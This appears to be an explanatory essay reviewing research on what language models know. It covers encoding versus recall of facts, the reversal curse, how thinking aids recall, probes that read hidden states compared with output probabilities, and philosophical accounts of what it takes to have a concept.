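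Questions about the same fact are not independent, since a model that has never heard of Oasis will probably fail all of them, and this makes the artificial gap smaller. GPT-5's results allow a rough estimate of how much the all-of-four rule matters. Among the facts it encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65% (61.6 divided by 95.3). If passing both questions in either direction were enough to count as knowing a fact, GPT-5 without thinking would know about 92% of the facts it encoded (82.9 + 74 − 65). In more than three quarters of its apparent recall failures, GPT-5 could reliably produce the fact in one direction.

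Calderon and colleagues checked several of their other choices. They treated vague answers in three different ways, compared their grader with a second one (the two agreed on 98.2% of responses), and confirmed that eight answers per question gave stable results. They also varied the pass threshold. Even at 0.99, where every gradable answer to at least one context task has to be right, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts. This is good evidence that the high encoding rates did not come from a few lucky answers. But all of these checks kept the rule that a fact counts as encoded with one pass and as known only with four.

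A comparison of the two wordings of each question showed no significant difference in 104 tests. The wordings were therefore about equally hard on average, but the all-of-four rule depends on whether a model passed both wordings for the same facts, which this comparison does not show.

The same problem affects the study's finding about rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% and 63.3%, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. But suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each question about a popular fact and an 80% chance for a rare one, with each result independent of the others. The encoding rates would be 99.8% and 96%, and the recall rates 81% and 41%. Rare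 facts being harder in every format can therefore produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall.

Comparisons that apply the same rule to both sides are more reliable. These include comparing direct questions with reverse questions, and comparing answers given with and without thinking.

### Can a model guess the missing words?

The encoding rate could also be too high if the article helps a model infer a fact it never stored. The extracts average 116 words, which is long enough to contain clues. If an extract places Oasis in Manchester and stops before the name of a club, there are far fewer plausible clubs to choose from.

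Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out easy completions. They told it to reject "Iran", for example, as the completion of a sentence about a strait whose name the text also gives in Persian. But the same instructions allow "first modern Olympics" as the completion of a sentence about a refurbished stadium in Athens that hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of some event. A model could guess that completion without having stored anything about the stadium.

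Correct guesses of this kind can be common. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, an older model, had completed correctly and other researchers had used to study recall. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on surface cues, such as a Swedish-sounding name suggesting that someone was born in Sweden. When they asked models about invented people, the models often gave the same answer across several rewordings, so consistency doesn't prove that a model has stored a fact either.

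Even when a model completes a passage word for word, it may not have stored that passage. *Train Once, Answer All* describes a test in which researchers give a model the first 25 tokens of a passage and check whether it writes the next 25 exactly. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models can do this for some passages that researchers had removed from the training data. In one case the model only had to continue a list of dates, and in another it continued a list of American presidents and their terms, which it had presumably learned from other pages. Continuing the dates doesn't show that the model stored a fact, but continuing the list of presidents probably does, though not that it stored a copy of that passage.

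The results for small models suggest that WikiProfile's articles don't reveal most of the answers. Gemma3-1B received the same extracts and encoded only 14% of the facts. Larger models are better at using clues, so this doesn't show how many of GPT-5's completions were guesses. A fairer test would replace the subject's name with an invented one and count how often the model still gave the original answer.

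### The reversal curse

GPT-5's lower score on reverse questions is an example of the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who directed that film, the models were no more likely to give Barrington's name than a random name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens.

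In WikiProfile, the difficulty with reverse questions disappears when models can choose from a list. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse multiple-choice questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both directions and fail only at recalling it in reverse.

There is another explanation. If the options include Oasis, a model can start from the name, recall that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and match that to the question. It then needs only the forward link. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found strong evidence that models work this way. They trained six models on two sets of invented celebrities and asked for the name that fits a description:

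| Order in the training sentences | Open question | Multiple choice (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3% to 3.9% | 65% to 78% |
| Description, then name | 85% to 94% | 22% to 31% |

The second row is surprising because the models could answer the open question but were near chance when the answer was one of the options. Lin and colleagues explain both rows by the models' tendency to start from names. When they asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact started from a name in at least 70% of cases under every condition. This works if the training text put names first, but if it put descriptions first, the model has to go backwards from each name and fails. So passing a reverse multiple-choice question doesn't show that a model has a reverse link, and failing a multiple-choice question doesn't show that a fact is missing.

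It may even be wrong to treat the two directions as one fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by hiding words and having the model fill them in. The methods worked only if the hidden words sometimes included the subject. When the researchers never hid it, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this. Inside the models that had overcome the curse, a fact and its reverse looked no more alike than largely unrelated facts, as if the model had stored two separate entries. The models were small and the facts invented, but if large models work the same way, failing a reverse question can mean that the reverse entry is missing.

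Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, extend this idea from directions to answer formats. They followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. Once the model could produce a fact in one format and was competent in a second, they expected the fact to appear in the second. In 47.9% of cases, it did not appear by the expected point. This figure probably overstates how separate the formats are, because they counted the model as competent in a format once it could handle a quarter of the facts.

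Their experiments on finished models are harder to explain away. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of internal components that the model needed only for that combination. In one set of facts about official languages, switching off these components lowered accuracy on the targeted combination by 29% to 89%, but by no more than 8% for the same fact in other formats or for other facts in the same format. The search was designed to find such sets, and the components might connect a format to a shared fact instead of holding a separate copy. Either way, a model can lose the ability to give a fact in one format while still giving it in another.

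### Why thinking helps

Thinking narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let a model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a stored fact. They reject the first explanation for models trained to think, because thinking made these models' correct answers more consistent. Consistency fell in most of the Gemma3 models, which were not trained to think and did so only because they were prompted to.

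To choose between the other two explanations, the researchers note that thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the unknown facts that a model had not encoded, a much smaller share than of the unknown facts it had encoded. This fits recall, but near misses could also explain part of the difference. A model that has encoded a fact may already pass three of the four questions and need only one more, while a model that has not encoded it probably has more questions left to pass.

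In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) test the explanations more directly by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler. The filler gave the model no information, so the improvement must have come from extra computation on information it already had.

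Filler never worked as well as real thinking, and the rest of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts. Without thinking, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The researchers then turned thinking off and supplied the facts from that list without the answer, and the model was right again. Nine names don't logically imply a tenth, so the model seems to have recalled the answer rather than deduced it. However, false facts in the thinking make a wrong answer more likely. When every checkable fact in the thinking was correct, 41.4% of final answers were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers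 to the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues also sampled up to 100 answers per question. Thinking still raised the share of questions with at least one right answer, nearly doubling it in some cases. So models can fail to produce some facts in a hundred attempts without thinking, yet produce them with thinking. Failing with thinking doesn't show that a fact is missing either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a reasoning model to think step by step improved its recall by about one percentage point, and that further training can teach models to recall more of what they have stored.

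A higher reasoning setting made little difference to accuracy when Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked models such as GPT 5.4 for share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Their result probably differs from that of Calderon and colleagues partly because they compared different amounts of reasoning, while Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. It may also be hard for a model to recall anything that leads to the score of a particular game.

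### How much a wrong answer shows

Researchers usually can't be sure which real facts a model saw in training. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by training eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. In both stages, a wrong answer to an open question would have been poor evidence that the model had learned nothing about the fact.

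In such cases, the models may retain only partial knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues taught the models a new answer to replace an old one, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both as correct. They could recognise the old answer, but not that it was out of date.

The table of profiles shows roughly how often a failure means that a fact is missing. Without thinking, GPT-5 missed at least one of the four questions for 38.5% of the facts, and it had failed to encode 4.8% of all the facts. By this measure, only about one in eight of its failures involved a missing fact. For Gemma3-1B, the share was 86%. A wrong answer is therefore strong evidence that a fact is missing if the model is very small, but weak evidence if it is large. If GPT-5 guessed some of its completions, its true share is higher than one in eight.

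The share of failures caused by missing facts also depends on the subject. Calderon and colleagues chose facts because models had probably seen them in training, so we can learn little about obscure facts from their results. Davidson and colleagues found that models did worst on winning lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw. A model that gets one of those numbers wrong is much more likely never to have learned it than a model that gets a widely discussed fact wrong.

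A single wrong answer shows only that the model did not produce the fact for that question under those conditions. To argue that the fact is missing, a tester needs failures that can't be explained by difficulty recalling a stored fact. If the model can't complete the original text, can't answer the question or its reverse even with thinking, and can't recognise the answer more often than chance, the fact is most likely missing. A probe might still find it in the model's hidden states.

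## Do a model's internal states hold knowledge that its answers leave out?

A model's internal states often hold knowledge that its answers leave out, but how much depends on which outputs they are compared with. Hidden states can hold far more than the model's written answers show, but only slightly more than the probabilities behind those answers. A probe can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows.

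### Knowledge as ranking

Part of the gap between encoding and recall in the previous section came from testing one leniently and the other strictly. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying one definition of knowledge to both outputs and hidden states. Under this definition, a model knows the answer to a question to the extent that a score taken from the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

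Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. "George Eliot" is correct, and so is "Mary Ann Evans", her real name. Some method of scoring gives these results:

| Candidate | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | Yes | 0.80 |
| Jane Austen | No | 0.55 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0.40 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.30 |
| Charles Dickens | No | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. George Eliot scores higher than all three wrong names, and Mary Ann Evans scores higher than two of them but lower than Jane Austen. The score therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and the model's knowledge of this fact, *K*, is 0.83:

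$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{correct answers} \times \text{wrong answers}} = \frac{5}{2 \times 3} \approx 0.83$$

A random score would average 0.5. If *K* is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to that score.

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can also use its hidden states. Hidden knowledge exists if some internal score gives a higher average *K* across a set of facts than every external score, by more than chance variation would explain. Nobody can try every external score, so Gekhman and colleagues tried three:

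- The probability that the model writes the answer
- The same probability, averaged over the answer's tokens
- P(True), for which the model sees the question with a proposed answer and chooses A for correct or B for incorrect; the score is the probability of A

The internal score came from a linear probe, which estimates whether an answer is correct by multiplying each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

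*K* is closely related to AUC, the measure most studies of probes report. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But *K* compares answers to the same question, while AUC usually pools cases from many questions, which can make a score look better than it is. Suppose a model gets eight out of ten easy questions right and two out of ten hard ones. A score that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one has an AUC of 0.80 (counting ties as half), even though it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question because it rates them equally.

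### A thousand attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions with hard-to-guess answers: a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and another language model marked the answers. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Whenever the model had not produced the reference answer, the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

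The probe had a higher average *K* than all three external scores for every model and type of question. On average it beat the best external score by a relative 40%, with leads of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. It never wrote "Volvo Buses", the reference answer. The two correct and four wrong candidates made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The answer's probability was higher for the correct answer in three pairs, and its per-token probability in two. P(True) scored the correct answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

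On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also excluded questions where the model had given the right answer in other words. This is unlikely to be luck. For questions about spouses, the models produced more than 200 different candidates per question on average, so random scores would almost never have put the right one first.

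However, the models gave short answers to a single wording of each question, and a fact that a model never produced under this prompt might appear under another. *Thinking to Recall* found that a model that thinks before answering can give correct answers that it misses in a hundred attempts without thinking.

In practice, the probe also helped less than one might expect from the 40%. Under greedy decoding, the models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Picking the candidate with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for picking the most probable candidate. The probe reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates, which requires already knowing those answers.

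### Does the model know the answer, or does the probe?

To check whether a probe has simply learned the task itself, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech from the model's hidden states. In the control task, each word instead has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, gives the resulting measure:

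$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 90% on the control, its 95% on the real task would be weak evidence about the model.

Random labels do not catch every problem, because correct answers may look different from incorrect ones. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) asked small models to write conclusions that follow from premises. Probes seemed to predict which conclusions would be correct, but ten visible features of the answers, such as length and format, predicted correctness better. For a model with four billion parameters, the visible features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot many wrong answers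 without looking inside the model.

Flawed labels can make the problem worse. Villuri and colleagues counted 15.7% of the answers as correct when they matched keywords, but only 5.5% when two stronger language models marked the answers strictly. Keyword marks depend partly on an answer's wording, so a probe that detects only wording can appear to detect correctness.

Hidden states may also reflect something that often goes together with truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. A model may associate Barack Obama so strongly with Chicago that it gives the city as his birthplace. To find such errors in LLaMA-3-8B, the researchers blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as one of association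 if this changed the model's probabilities a lot, and as largely independent of the subject if it changed them little.

Probes separated the second kind of error from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but the AUC for errors of association was only 0.58 to 0.69. A probe like this might detect guessing well and still miss the mistake about Obama.

Gekhman and colleagues took more care than most to avoid these problems. They trained their probe mainly to compare two answers the model had given to the same question, one right and one wrong, so it could not succeed just by recognising easy questions or familiar subjects. They also tested the probe on questions it had not been trained on, so it could not have memorised the facts.

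The controls do not rule out that the probe learned in part to recognise the standard name of a real person or company. The correct answers used for training matched the reference answers exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odd text. This cue would help the probe rank the reference answers that the researchers added, since those also have a standard form, but it would not explain the Volvo case, because "BMW" is a standard name too. Training the same probe on the answers without their questions would show how much this cue matters.

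Such doubts matter most when researchers treat a probe as the standard for judging outputs. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) treats probes as measures of competence, and probabilities and prompts as measures of performance. On pairs of sentences that differ in syntax, probes scored 97% and prompts 56.1%. As a control, the researchers replaced each sentence's hidden state with random numbers. Random numbers contain no information about new sentences, so this control would score near chance even if the ungrammatical sentences shared an obvious surface feature. The study therefore shows that hidden states differ between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but not that the difference reflects grammar.

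*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses what a probe detects. It removes a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states and checks whether the model's predictions change. It found that a probe can easily detect a property that matters little to the predictions.

Finally, a probe for truth may not work outside the data it was trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that such probes generally fail on new tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual statements missed some kinds of lie, but that a probe trained on all the kinds at once did well on each. Even a probe that works on several datasets may be measuring how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions about its own probes.

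### A model that always answers YES

For their main experiment, Villuri and colleagues used a task in which answers have no visible features to exploit. Models saw a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and had to reply YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. The researchers paired each of 600 sets of premises with one valid conclusion and one invalid one. The two conclusions differed by a single edit, which usually turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. The arguments came from 30 logical structures, so the researchers could train a probe on 29 of them and test it on the remaining one.

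Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers gave no sign that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Yet a probe trained on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's logits for YES and NO gave an AUC of 0.887, without any training or access to hidden states.

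A model can rank conclusions well and still give every one the same answer. Suppose its margins are 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions and 4 and 3 for two invalid ones. Every margin is above zero, so it answers YES to all four and gets half of them right. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so the AUC is 1. Moving the threshold for YES from 0 to 4.5 would make every answer correct.

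Qwen3-0.6B had the same problem, though it was less clear-cut. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The threshold was about 2.9, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it relied on knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

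Showing the model four worked examples also raised accuracy to 81%. The examples moved the average margin very close to zero, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly the same. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by correcting the threshold, without teaching the model much about logic. When the model reasoned at length before answering, accuracy reached 90%, which suggests that the reasoning did more than correct the threshold.

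The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES almost every time, even though it had not gone through the common training stage that teaches models to give answers people like. That stage therefore may not explain why Qwen3-0.6B says YES so often.

The same pattern appeared across five models and 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Ranking quality varied much less. When a model in these tests seemed to lose its knowledge after a change of wording, usually only its threshold had moved.

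This knowledge may not all be about logic. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B still had an AUC of 0.817 when the model saw only the conclusion. Many of the invalid conclusions contained a negation, and some were presumably less plausible. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, with an AUC of 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

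If a model's answers carry no information, comparing its logit margin with a probe can help to explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Logit margin | Probe | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks well, with the threshold in the wrong place | Ranks well | A new threshold |
| Concealment | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the hidden states |
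| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing that the probe can find |

On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, and only this small difference fits concealment. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the difference shrank to 0.008.

The researchers built a second task to check that a probe does not find knowledge everywhere. In this task, an ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where the ant ends up, such as "the ant is at (−3, 2)". Every false position is the true end point of another path of similar length, so the claim alone does not reveal whether it is true. A probe that received only the claims scored exactly 0.5.

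Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A linear probe could miss knowledge stored in a more complicated form, but this result makes it unlikely that the method alone produced the high scores on the logic task.

On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704, which is 0.204 above chance, while the margin reached 0.587, only 0.087 above chance. Less than half of what the probe could detect therefore reached the output. This is closer to concealment, although Villuri and colleagues call it a miniature version of the logic result.

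The three cases do not cover every failure. In some tests, the models had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't. With one order of the options, the four-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. The model could tell the two apart, but it had matched the letters to the wrong verdicts. Moving the threshold cannot correct a reversed ranking. A tester could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 0.97, but would need some labelled examples to know to do so.

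The eight-billion-parameter model scored lower than the version half its size only because it did not always follow the instructions. When it could reply freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and these counted as wrong. Its accuracy was therefore 84.8%, compared with 93.2% for the smaller model. It was 93.7% among the responses that could be scored, and 94.2% using the logit margin with a fitted threshold.

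The four-billion-parameter model got 82 answers wrong, and a probe of its internal states gave the right verdict on 63% of them. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence supports this for the logic task. But both tasks are synthetic and in English, the largest model has eight billion parameters, and the prompt contains everything the model needs, so no question requires it to recall a fact.

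### Separating a judgment from its expression

The reversed letters suggest that a model can form a judgment and then fail to express it. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to separate the judgment from its expression inside the model. In their main test, models judge whether an answer they gave earlier is correct.

The researchers begin with a simple readout. They ask "Is the proposed answer correct?" and subtract the average hidden state for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones to get a direction, *w*. The further a new hidden state lies along *w*, the more likely the answer is to be correct, according to the readout.

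Next they keep the answer the same and change the instructions. For example, they might ask for True or False instead of Yes or No, and then subtract one hidden state from the other. Since only the instructions have changed, the difference should reflect how the model has to express its judgment. Across many inputs, these differences lie mostly along a few shared directions, typically about eight. Jang and colleagues call these the expression subspace. If the columns of a matrix *E* are these directions, the researchers can remove them from the readout:

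$$w_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *w* unchanged, and *EE*<sup>⊤</sup>*w* is the part of *w* that lies in the expression subspace. Labels are needed to find *w* but not the subspace.

The table gives the average AUC across four models and four sets of questions. The researchers did not use the second or third instruction to find the subspace for these questions, although they had used negated questions from other tasks.

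| Instruction | Model's own margin | Plain readout | Isolated readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer correct?" Yes or No | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" Yes or No | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |
| Answer No if it is correct, Yes if it is not | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |

The plain readout worsens as much as the model's answers do when the instructions change. A tester who relied on it might conclude that the model had lost its judgment, even though the isolated readout could still detect it. The effect was larger for the other two tasks. When the researchers negated a question about whether a response was safe, the plain readout fell to 0.480, while the isolated one reached 0.891.

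The problem appears in the model's later layers. Halfway through the layers, the plain readout works about equally well under all three instructions, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.79. Near the end, its AUC is 0.81 for the ordinary question but falls to about 0.64 for the other two instructions.

Jang and colleagues also found evidence that the models use this information. Adding the direction *w* to the hidden states at an intermediate layer made models more likely to call an answer correct, while adding random directions had almost no effect. The share of "correct" verdicts rose by 9.3 percentage points from the weakest to the strongest setting, so other factors also influence the verdict.

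Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, make a similar distinction for maths problems that have no solution. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. When a prompt hinted that the problem might be unsolvable, the second probe often changed its prediction while the first did not. The reverse was less common. Xiros and colleagues infer that hints mainly change what a model says rather than what it knows. However, the first probe learned from the true answers, so it may detect signs of unsolvability that the model never uses. It was also less accurate than the second probe for every model, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.87.

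### How much is hidden from the best output-based test?

The isolated readout has a large advantage when the instructions are awkward, but testers can usually choose the instructions. A fairer comparison is with the model's margin when the question is simple. Both *K* and AUC measure how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so the same percentage lead can be calculated for each:

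| Task | Logit margin | Internal readout | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 9% |
| Logical conclusions, Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 1% |
| Short paths on a grid, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.587 | 0.704 | 20% |
| Correctness of the model's own answers | 0.788 | 0.818 | 4% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.864 | 0.866 | Under 1% |
| Whether a response is safe | 0.894 | 0.902 | 1% |

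The first three rows come from Villuri and colleagues and the last three from Jang and colleagues. For most of these tasks, the model's probabilities reveal nearly as much as its hidden states. In *Inside-Out*, however, the hidden states' lead was between 14% and 57%.

A bad threshold cannot explain that larger lead. P(True) compares only the probabilities of the letters A and B, so it depends entirely on the logit margin *m* between them:

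$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

A higher margin always gives a higher P(True), so the two scores rank answers in the same order. Moving the threshold would change which answers count as true, but not their order, and *K* depends only on the order. Gekhman and colleagues had therefore already compared their probe with the kind of output score that Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the probe still did better.

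The two studies also test different abilities. Judging a logical conclusion means working from premises the model is given, but to name the maker of an obscure bus, it has to recall a fact it may have seen only a few times in training. When a model has to recall facts, its hidden states could hold much more knowledge that its answers leave out, and the logic study doesn't rule this out.

Some of the lead in *Inside-Out* probably comes from a weak output test, however. *K* cannot exceed 1, so a lead of 57% means Gemma's best external score averaged no more than about 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from random scoring. The P(True) prompt asked for answers as letters, which Villuri and colleagues found can confuse a model. In the study by Jang and colleagues, replacing Yes and No with A and B lowered the margin's AUC from 0.788 to 0.744 but the isolated readout's only from 0.818 to 0.808,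 which doubled the gap between them. The probe in *Inside-Out* also learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) had no training.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, give another estimate for facts. They tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 questions each, and looked at cases in which the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top choice. They then checked whether the hidden states in the middle layers ranked that token above up to eight answers to similar questions, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. They used three methods:

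| Method | Share of failures in which the correct token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Logit lens with a correction for each layer | 33% to 43% |
| Trained probe | 27% to 31% |
| Same probe trained on random labels | 10% to 15% |

The last row is close to the 11% that a random choice among nine candidates would give. The trained probe beat it by 14 to 21 percentage points, so the hidden states contain information about the right answer in a substantial minority of failures. But the three methods often disagreed about which failures these were, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%. The model's final probabilities might also have ranked the correct token above the other eight candidates, since a failure meant only that some other token came first.

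Ruscio and Thompson also changed the final hidden state to give the correct token as much support as correct answers usually have. That token then became the top choice in 83% to 92% of failures. This is limited evidence of hidden knowledge, because the researchers had to know the answer to make the change. If the change had released something the model already held, it should have worked best where the answer was readable in the middle layers, but it worked slightly less well there. Even with the right first token, the models completed the answer correctly in only 30% to 38% of failures.

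The best current estimate is therefore that when a model judges something it has been given and the question is simple, its hidden states hold little that its probabilities do not. For obscure facts, the hidden states probably hold more, but the 40% average from *Inside-Out* is likely to overstate how much. A fairer test would ask P(True) in several wordings, with Yes and No instead of letters, and train a small classifier to combine the resulting probabilities, using the same 2,000 questions the probe was trained on. If the probe still did much better, it would be hard to attribute the gap to the choice of output test.

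## What must a system do to count as having a concept?

Ranking true claims above false ones can show that a model knows facts, but having a concept takes more. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what else it takes, and their accounts call for different tests. For most concepts, passing a test of one kind of output shows only part of what these accounts require, and failing one rarely shows that the model lacks the concept.

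### Sorting and inferring

One account treats having a concept as a set of abilities. Fodor (2004) describes this view in *Having Concepts* in order to attack it. According to the view, people who have the concept of a tree can sort trees from other things and draw inferences that depend on the concept. For example, if they hear that an old woman swallowed a tree, they will accept that she swallowed something vegetable. They would not accept this if they heard that she had swallowed a fly.

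Not every concept involves both sorting and inference. AND involves no sorting, because nothing in the world is an AND. Having the concept means inferring P from "P and Q" but not from "P or Q". A tester could in principle check this with yes/no verdicts alone, as long as the questions included enough invalid inferences to catch a model that always answers Yes. For TREE, verdicts on inferences would not test whether the model can sort trees from other things.

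Asking for a definition tests these abilities less directly. Shea (2024) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Concepts* that satisfactory definitions are hard to find for all but a few concepts, and that experiments count against the idea that people sort things by consulting definitions. So a person may have the concept of a tree without being able to define "tree". Someone who can recite a good definition but can't recognise a tree lacks one of the two abilities.

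Being able to sort things may also not be enough to have a concept of them. Shea points out that English speakers can clearly hear the difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having any way to think about either sound. A model might likewise separate two kinds of input without being able to reason about the difference.

Fodor objects to the ability view on the grounds that nobody can say which inferences count toward having a concept. If they all count, two people with different beliefs about trees have different concepts, and they can't disagree about trees because they are thinking about different things. If only some count, we need a principle for picking them out, and Fodor thinks nobody has found one that separates the inferences belonging to a concept from ordinary beliefs about the world.

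Testers have to separate questions about a concept from questions about related facts. A model that denies that trees are plants seems to lack the concept of a tree, while one that gets the lifespan of an oak wrong seems only to lack a fact. Many questions fall in between, so a model's score for the concept depends on which of them the tester includes.

### Concepts as mental representations

Fodor thinks that having the concept DOG is just being able to think about dogs as dogs, and that it doesn't depend on what a person knows about dogs. Even if dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone can think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking about them as dogs.

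Shea reports that cognitive scientists, too, now usually treat concepts as mental representations. These are physical items in the thinker's brain that refer to things in the world and can be combined in deliberate thought. He distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the information a thinker uses with the concept. A person's conception of birds may include a typical bird that flies, a few remembered birds, a rough theory of what makes an animal a bird, and assorted facts. People use different parts of a conception on different occasions, so any one task samples only the parts used for it.

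A wrong answer can therefore come from a mistaken conception. Someone who thinks arthritis occurs in muscles has a poor conception of it. But Shea holds that their concept can still refer to the same disease as a doctor's, which explains why they are wrong about arthritis rather than right about something else.

If concepts are representations, a system's outputs are only indirect evidence that it has a concept. Answers of one kind are good evidence only if the tester can rule out other ways the system could have produced them.

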